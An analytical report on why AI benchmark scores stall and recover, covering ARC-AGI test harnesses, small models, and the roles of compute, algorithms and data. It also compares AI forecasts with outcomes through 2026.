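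Frieder's entry scored about 30 points higher than Nguyen and Trinh's best, although both used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on four GPUs of the same type for at most twelve hours. The difference must come from how they compressed, trained and used the model. But better open models also explain much of the improvement since 2025. Qwen3.8-27B, as released in August 2026, scored 42.4%, while the system that won the previous contest scored 24.03% despite being built specially for these puzzles.

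### Synthetic data and familiarity with the format

NVARC succeeded in 2025 with a model trained on 3.26 million samples, which suggested that synthetic puzzles were essential. Nguyen and Trinh generated another 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 different rules, and checked that a solver could identify the right rule from the demonstrations and could not use simple shortcuts. None of the NVARC models trained on these puzzles did better than the one trained only on the additional real tasks. A model trained on both the real tasks and all the new puzzles scored 28.61%, slightly below their starting model.

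The starting model had already learned from a great deal of synthetic data, so this doesn't show that such data is useless. The new puzzles also differed from the real ones in some ways. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks. Synthetic data may have been necessary to get a small model started, but adding more, at least of this kind, had stopped helping.

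Commercial models may have learned from ARC puzzles in a less visible way. The organisers' test prompt shows grids as digits and doesn't mention colours. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organisers' analysis, says that models nevertheless used the correct colour for each digit in their reasoning. The benchmark assigns colours to digits arbitrarily, so these models had almost certainly seen ARC data in training.

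A model that hasn't memorised the hidden answers may still have learned which rules the puzzles tend to use, which leaves it fewer possibilities to consider. Chollet and colleagues regard this as a new form of contamination that a private test set can't prevent, because the hidden tasks resemble the public ones. Familiarity probably raised scores, but it can't have been enough without better reasoning, because GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024 even though the public tasks had been online since 2019.

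Testing models in a new format gives a rough idea of how much they depend on the old one. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and memory, so only some of that gap can be due to the unfamiliar format.

### Tiny models

In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3, which is about 25,000 times as large, scored 0%. This comparison suggests that the stall on ARC-AGI-1 was not a matter of scale.

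TRM makes up for its small size by using the same network repeatedly. It starts with a rough answer and a set of numbers that serve as working memory. The network updates the memory several times based on the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the memory to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct early mistakes. Training rewards improvements to the answer at each stage.

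An even smaller system, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It starts with random weights and looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description has to capture the rule. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming GPU and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one such GPU, using the public puzzles with the test answers hidden.

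TRM and Vakde's network were scored on the public tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with the private records. One 2024 system scored 62.8% on the public evaluation tasks but only 47.5% on the semi-private ones. Even so, the small networks' results make it hard to argue that ARC-AGI-1 required a large model. Spending more on computation did not make a clear difference in 2024 either. Entrants on a separate leaderboard could spend about 1,000 times as much per entry as those in the main contest, but their best score was 53.6%, compared with the main contest's 55.5%.

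Small networks did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where TRM scored 8% and Vakde's network 7%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program search without any neural network did slightly better, scoring 13.33% on the public tasks with 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Combined with NVARC, their system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC alone averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's tests, with a standard deviation of about two points between runs, so part of the difference could be chance.

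Small models have since improved on ARC-AGI-2 as well. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard. NVARC's model, about fifty times as large, had scored 27.64% on hidden tasks a year earlier. But the entries above 85% and the commercial models above 90% are far ahead, and the documented ones build on large pretrained models.

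## Interactive puzzles: when the test setup held scores down

On ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July 2026. By November, a newer OpenAI model had a perfect score. The models had improved a great deal in those four months, but the harness had also lowered the July score by deleting the model's private reasoning after every move. Several models have since taken the test with and without that restriction, so it is possible to estimate its effect.

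### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of short turn-based video games with no instructions, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what these actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

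The organisers' paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each, one semi-private and one fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the organisers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two people finished it. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody finished each one, not that a typical person could finish them all.

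### A score based on the number of moves

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needed compared with people who were also playing for the first time:

level score = (h / a)²

Here *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among the testers who completed the level. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

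This invented agent completes three of the five levels in a game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 100 | 9% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.09) / 15, or about 12%. If it had matched the human baseline on the same three levels, it would have scored 40%.

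An agent that beats the baseline on a level gets a limited bonus, which can make up for a slower level in the same game. It can therefore score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, though it must complete them all.

Squaring makes early progress hard to see. An agent that finishes every level but takes three times as many actions as people scores 11%. If an agent completes the same levels with a quarter of the actions, its score rises 16-fold, about as much as the rise from 0.5% in March to 7.8% in July. The organisers also end an attempt once the agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. They consider the effect on scores negligible because finishing a level that slowly would add very little, but an agent that runs out of actions also can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight.

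### Verified scores in two harnesses

ARC Prize's usual harness, Standard, gives every model the same short prompt and carries forward whatever the model writes in its reply, so the model can leave notes for itself. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table shows scores on the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
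|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but that is too high to be its Standard score. It also lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, so a chart drawn from it would mix the two harnesses.

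Recordings of the games show some of the improvement. On a public game with a mirror rule, Claude Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to finish the first level and never stated the rule. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the rule by the fifth frame and finished in 24 actions, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scoring formula gives about 32 times as much credit for the faster finish. But on the fourth level of another game, Opus 4.8 spent about 490 actions on five theories that contradicted one another.

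The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to better logical reasoning. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window allowed only one run, below the model's maximum reasoning effort, so it might have done better with more time to think.

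ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only their next action, so they left themselves no notes. In June it changed the Standard harness's prompt to say explicitly that the reply would carry over to the next turn. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The March scores of 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore understate what those models could do even with the Standard harness.

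### What the harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute part of the problem to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn.

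The model also gradually lost access to its earlier moves, because the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 frames fit within that limit, while a single level can take hundreds of moves.

OpenAI therefore ran the 25 public games with two settings it also uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns, and compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

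With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares these scores directly, but they don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score was about 58% of its public one. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, the model would score around 22% on the semi-private games.

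The September tests allow a cleaner comparison because GPT-6 Astra played the same semi-private games in both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's score and the cost of the whole test at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
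|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and also lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. In the Standard harness, the model probably used most of the extra reasoning to work out again what it had understood on earlier turns.

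### One setup for every model?

ARC Prize wanted the same plain setup for every provider, so that the official score would measure how well a model copes with something new, not the ingenuity of people who build software around it. To support this choice, *ARC-AGI-3* cites an early test of a Duke University harness that let a model search its past moves with Python code. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The organisers concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

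But neither game in that test was among the three that researchers could use when designing their harnesses, so the Duke harness did carry over to at least one unfamiliar game. A model that scored 0.5% overall could already play that game almost as efficiently as people when it had access to its own history.

OpenAI argued that its two settings were not specific to ARC-AGI-3. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and most of its users run them with that reasoning available, so a harness that removes it tests the model under unusual conditions. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report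 the settings and costs.

The original setup may also not have been neutral. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions even though the harness was the same.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is more informative than choosing one. The Provider Adapter is closer to ordinary use and to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember their earlier thinking. But it no longer separates the best models, which all score between 97% and 100%. In the Standard harness they still range from 50% to 81%, and the order changes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points there but trails it by two with the adapter. Part of that difference may reflect how well each model writes notes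 to itself.

### Separating better models from a better setup

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 99.9% when it announced the model, and news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison in its launch coverage, later pointed out that the two scores came from different test harnesses.

With the same Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model accounts for 55 points of the 92-point difference. Switching GPT-6 Astra to the Provider Adapter added the other 37.

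The split would be different if the harness had changed first. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games with settings much like the adapter's, so the adapter would probably have added no more than about 30 points to its semi-private score. The newer model would then account for at least 60 points. In either order, the better model contributed more than the better setup. But someone who saw only the Standard scores in September would have thought AI was still far from solving these games.

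A score near zero can therefore reflect both a weak model and a setup that gets in its way. Reading the records of individual games helped separate the two causes here. ARC Prize found the missing notes this way, and OpenAI found the missing reasoning. The next step is to run the same model in a different harness to see how much of the weakness remains. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the weakness remained.

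### Harnesses that turn the game into a program

Harnesses made specifically for ARC-AGI-3 raised scores further. One, Schema, has the model decide which parts of the grid are objects and write the game's rules as a program. The model checks whether the program reproduces what has happened so far, corrects it if necessary, and tests plans in it before making a real move. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier agent that works in much the same way. The approach suits the scoring rule because moves inside the program don't count as actions.

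In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report scores of 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. They did not change the models' weights. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games and Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9%.

These results need more caution than the verified ones. Zeng and colleagues scored Schema themselves, and only on public games, which anyone can study while designing a harness. They also reran every game that scored below 80%, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the higher score, so reruns could only raise the result. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% by replaying human solutions, which shows that a public score can mean little.

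Results on hidden games suggest that harnesses of this kind do more than exploit the public games. In the 2026 contest, Frieder's agents, which used an open model on a single GPU, recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. They scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Both scores are above GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness, though the sets of games may differ.

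### A low period of months

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 10% for about four months after the launch and reached 100% within eight months. This low period was too short to count as a plateau like the one on ARC-AGI-1, which lasted years. Even counting from a preview contest in July 2025, it lasted about a year. The winner of that contest, a small network that learned which actions change the screen, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a harness can hold scores down, but it doesn't show that changing the harness has ended a stall of many years.

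Many less capable models still score low. In autumn 2026, ARC Prize reported scores of 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.6% for Inkling 2 Small, although Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2.

According to Faisal, nobody has yet won the contest's $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

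## Scale, method or data: comparing the cases

A different harness alone raised scores sharply on ARC-AGI-3, but ending the stalls that lasted for years took larger changes. The table lists the main cases, each with the experiment that best isolates one factor, or the closest comparison if no such experiment exists.

| Case | Length of stall | What was missing | What arrived | Strongest ablation or comparison |
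|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go before 2006 | About 6 years | A way to judge unfinished positions | Monte Carlo tree search | None that isolates it |
| Go before 2015 | About 3 years, a slowdown | Accurate judgement | Policy and value networks | Same machine: 1,457 Elo without the networks, 2,890 with them |
| Telephone speech | About 10 years of slow progress | A practical way to train deep networks | Deep networks trained on GPUs | Same data and number of weights: 22.4% errors with one hidden layer, 17.1% with seven |
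| Object detection | 2–3 years | Features learned from many labelled images | Networks pretrained on ImageNet | Same proposed regions: 35.1% with hand-designed features, 53.7% with learned ones |
| Montezuma's Revenge | About 3 years | Rewards early in the game | Bonuses for novelty | None on equal terms |
| NetHack | About 5 years | Reliable play over thousands of turns | A stronger general model that wrote its own harness | None for the win |
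| Winograd schemas | About 8 years, with few attempts | Broad knowledge of language | Pretraining and fine-tuning | On WinoGrande, 79.1% with fine-tuning, 80.2% without it for a model 200 times as large |
| MATH | About 1 year | Mathematical text | That text, plus majority voting | Largest model: 8.8% without either, 33.6% with the text, 50.3% with both |
| miniF2F | About 2 years, weak evidence | Enough proofs to learn from | Synthetic problems and a verifier | On Olympiad problems, far more search did not let earlier versions of AlphaProof's network catch up |
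| ARC-AGI-1 | About 4 years | Adapting to each task | Program repair, test-time training, long reasoning | GPT-4o: 5% answering directly, 43% with search and repair |

None of these results shows a plateau ending because someone ran the same method with more computation, though NetHack may be an exception, since OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's size. In some cases researchers had tried extra computation and gained little. Faster processors barely helped Go programs in the early 2000s, and PaLM did poorly on MATH even with 540 billion weights.

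But the last column is biased towards methods and data. It is easy to remove AlphaGo's networks and measure how much weaker it plays, whereas running an old method with a million times more computation is usually too expensive. Computation and data are also hard to separate once programs produce their own training examples. AlphaGo's value network learned from more than 30 million self-play games, which took computing time rather than human labour to produce. Studies that span several fields avoid some of this bias because they use decades of records instead of a few famous systems.

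### The case for computing power

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Citing chess, Go, speech and vision, he argued that general methods able to use more computation, mainly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His claim is about which methods win in the long run, and it doesn't imply that more computing power will get an old method past a plateau. Monte Carlo tree search fits his argument well, but it was also a new method.

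In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure the effect of computing power on performance. They collected records of both in five fields and fitted a line to the data for each field.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
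| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–94% | 18–22 per forecast length |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In each field, every gain of the same size takes ten times as much computing power as the last. The evidence is thin in places. The protein figure rests on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported computing power. The researchers had also planned to include four oil companies but had usable data for only one.

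The percentages measure how closely the points follow the line. They can't isolate how much of the progress computing power caused, because they also include the effects of anything else that improved steadily over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineers' experiments, such as weather forecasters testing whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast. For weather, they also state that the progress they attribute to computing power includes the contribution of the algorithms needed to use it.

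Chess shows how misleading the percentages can be. Computing power explains 88% of the variation there, but better programs alone would also have brought a large improvement. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Better hardware alone would have brought a large improvement too, since old chess programs play much better on modern computers.

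Go is the only case from the first table that Thompson and colleagues cover, and it has the loosest fit. At 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, gaining the 1,433 points that AlphaGo's networks added on one machine would take about 670,000 times as much computing power. The conversion is rough because the ratings come from different scales, but it gives an idea of how far a new method can depart from the line.

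### The case for better methods

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace compared the gains from better algorithms with those from better hardware in areas including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers. She found that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

Ho and colleagues estimate that developers of language models need only about one-sixth as much training computation each year to reach the same capability. They compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so the comparison shows how much capability grows with computation alone. They attributed the industry's remaining progress to better algorithms. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have happened with no increase in training computation.

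The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold, depending on which Llama family is the baseline. The estimate also doesn't separate methods from data, because "algorithms" here means everything other than the amount of training computation, including better filtering of the training text.

Data on successive Claude models, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), support the same conclusion. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

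A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion thread, points out that "most" may leave out the largest models. The figure also covers only the training of each finished model. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and synthetic data. Finding methods that save computation in the final training run can therefore take a lot of computation.

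### The case for data

In his 2016 essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that datasets hold AI back more than algorithms do. He listed six breakthroughs, including Deep Blue's win at chess and DeepMind's Atari program. On average they came 18 years after someone first proposed the main algorithm, but less than three years after the main dataset became available.

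With only six cases, adding one more can change the result noticeably. Conversational telephone speech is a good candidate, since researchers had suitable recordings for well over a decade before deep networks made good use of them. Including it with a 15-year wait would raise the average for datasets from under three years to more than four.

The choice of starting dates is a bigger problem. For image recognition, Wissner-Gross counted from the convolutional network of 1989, although the networks that succeeded on ImageNet also relied on later techniques such as dropout. For the data, he counted from the release of the dataset the winning system used. That dataset tends to be recent because researchers keep replacing old datasets with larger ones, so the time between its release and the system's success would often be short even if the new data had made no difference.

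Comparisons of training text measure the effect of data more directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did not test datasets in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but they cite a large study in which the computation needed to reach the same result differed by no more than a factor of three among most older collections of web text. The creators of one newer collection claim a tenfold gain. These savings are useful but small compared with the effect of the mathematical text in Minerva, which raised the MATH score more than a 60-fold increase in model size did. Data seems to matter most when it covers something that earlier training data largely lacked.

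### Why the shares don't add up

Each of these claims assigns a share of the progress to one ingredient. This doesn't work when the benefit of a new method is that extra computation helps more. For example, an old method and a new one might both start from a score of 20, but the old one gains 2 points for every tenfold increase in computation and the new one gains 6.

| | Original computation | 1,000 times the computation |
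|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20 | 26 |
| New method | 20 | 38 |

Two teams can correctly measure the same 18-point improvement and still attribute it differently, depending on which change they make first. A team that adopts the new method first sees no change, then gains 18 points from the extra computation, which appears to account for the whole improvement. A team that adds the computation first gains 6 points, then another 12 when it changes the method, so the method seems to account for two thirds.

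The MATH score rose from 1.5% with the smallest PaLM to 33.6% with the largest Minerva, both without majority voting. Training the small model on mathematical text accounts for 12.6 of those 32.1 points, or 39%, while doing the same with the large model accounts for 24.8 points, or 77%. The text therefore has no single correct share of the gain, because its share depends on the size of the model.

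Gundlach and colleagues measured how the value of a method changes with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes. The LSTM is an older language model design that reads text one piece at a time and updates a running memory. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is now the standard design. For each level of performance, they divided the computation the LSTM needed by the computation the Transformer needed.

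The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Someone who had tested both designs only on small models would have seen a useful improvement but greatly underestimated its value to a large company.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most other changes to the Transformer since 2017 gave about the same small benefit at every size they tested. They estimate that all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 together made training about 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 budgets. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with computation: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold, about 6.5 times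 as high. They suggest that the difference could come from causes such as better data and inaccuracies in their extrapolation.

That extrapolation goes far beyond their largest model, which had 29 million weights, and they acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. But the direction of the effect matters more here than its exact size. If a method's benefit grows with scale, a yearly rate such as the sixfold gain partly reflects growing budgets. An unchanged Transformer design appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, because companies train it with more computation, but it shows no progress when compared with slightly older Transformers.

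Improvements can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the benefits of changes they had tested one by one, they got a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. Estimating a combination's benefit from separate contributions can therefore overstate or understate it.

### Did overall capability keep rising?

When scores on one benchmark stall, AI progress may be slowing more widely, or systems may be improving in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index can help distinguish the two because it combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. It is the regularly updated version of the S-curve method described at the start.

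ARC-AGI-1 gives the clearest comparison. Until April 2024, the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year on Ho and colleagues' index of general capability. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1.60, and GPT-4o scored 1.77 a little over a year later, but GPT-4o solved only 5% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The record on miniF2F also rose by less than three points between 2022 and 2024. The index kept rising during both slow periods. It covers only language models, so it can't be used to make the same comparison for Go or speech.

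After April 2024, the index rose about twice as fast, at 0.69 units a year. This result needs some caution, because the detection method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, but later work supports it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress, around the time that models that reason at length appeared. These models improved two to three times as fast as others.

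The fourth measure, which uses programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use external tools, so recent training may help them less here. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. The acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work, in which case the index would overstate it.

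The speed-up also came at different times at different companies. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's only in late 2025. One explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. A smooth curve for the whole industry can hide separate jumps at individual companies.

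Pretraining loss stayed flat during a period of rapid progress. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. 机器之心's report lists three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, with the same loss of 0.279. Over those eight months, their score on Anthropic's version of the index rose from 130 to 140.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes a bigger gain at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

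Progress on a single measure can also speed up suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 reports that the index did not speed up by a similar factor. A jump on one measure is therefore no better a guide to overall progress than a stall.

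The index can only reflect skills that its benchmarks test, and Epoch AI notes that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it more broadly.

### Were there warning signs?

In several cases, the method that ended a stall had already worked on a smaller problem. Deep networks succeeded at recognising speech in the small TIMIT test before telephone calls, at labelling whole images before detecting objects in them, and at predicting expert Go moves before AlphaGo.

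These signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. Neural networks had shown some promise in speech recognition two decades before the breakthrough, and BERT's early results on Winograd schemas were discouraging a year before a model of the same design did well on them.

A promising method may look unremarkable in small tests if its benefit grows with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves only about 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A laboratory that screens ideas with small tests could easily discard such a method.

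A second possible sign is a large gap between what the best system solves and what all systems solve together. On ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, the entries together solved more than twice as many tasks as the winner. The sign failed on FrontierMath, where all tested models together had solved only slightly more Tier 4 problems than the best one as of January 2026, yet the record rose steeply over the next five months. Combining old results shows what current systems can do together, but is of little use for predicting what the next generation will do.

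Falling costs are perhaps the most useful of these signs, because they can make an impractical success routine. Greenblatt's program search would have needed millions of dollars to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, but later systems of the same type came within several points of 85% for a few dollars per task. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a capability that is 36 times too expensive to train today will be affordable in two years.

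None of this is a tested method of prediction. A fair test would also need to count the partial successes that led to no further progress, and nobody has done that for these benchmarks.

### How well forecasters did

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main exception, as they were slightly too optimistic.

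| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
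| Year when AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gives two main reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

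The S-curve behind the Epoch index supports the second point. With a steepness of 1, going from 2% to 4% takes a capability increase of 0.71 units, almost as much as the 0.81 needed to go from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12%, also a two-point gain, takes only 0.20. A doubling near the bottom of a benchmark is therefore a better warning sign than the small gain in points suggests.

Other evaluations found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were also fairly close on most of the other benchmarks, but were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an older survey in which AI researchers predicted 32 milestones, and concludes that their predictions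 were about right overall.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review by the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd estimates 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. His own revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also turn out too high.

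The largest error in Todd's comparison was about when AI would solve a famous open problem. The researchers' median date, given in December 2024, was 28 years too late. AI had not yet solved any such problem, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Todd had seen mathematics benchmark scores rise quickly, but he still gave only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new results than there turned out to be.

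## Where AI research done by AI is advancing and where it is stuck

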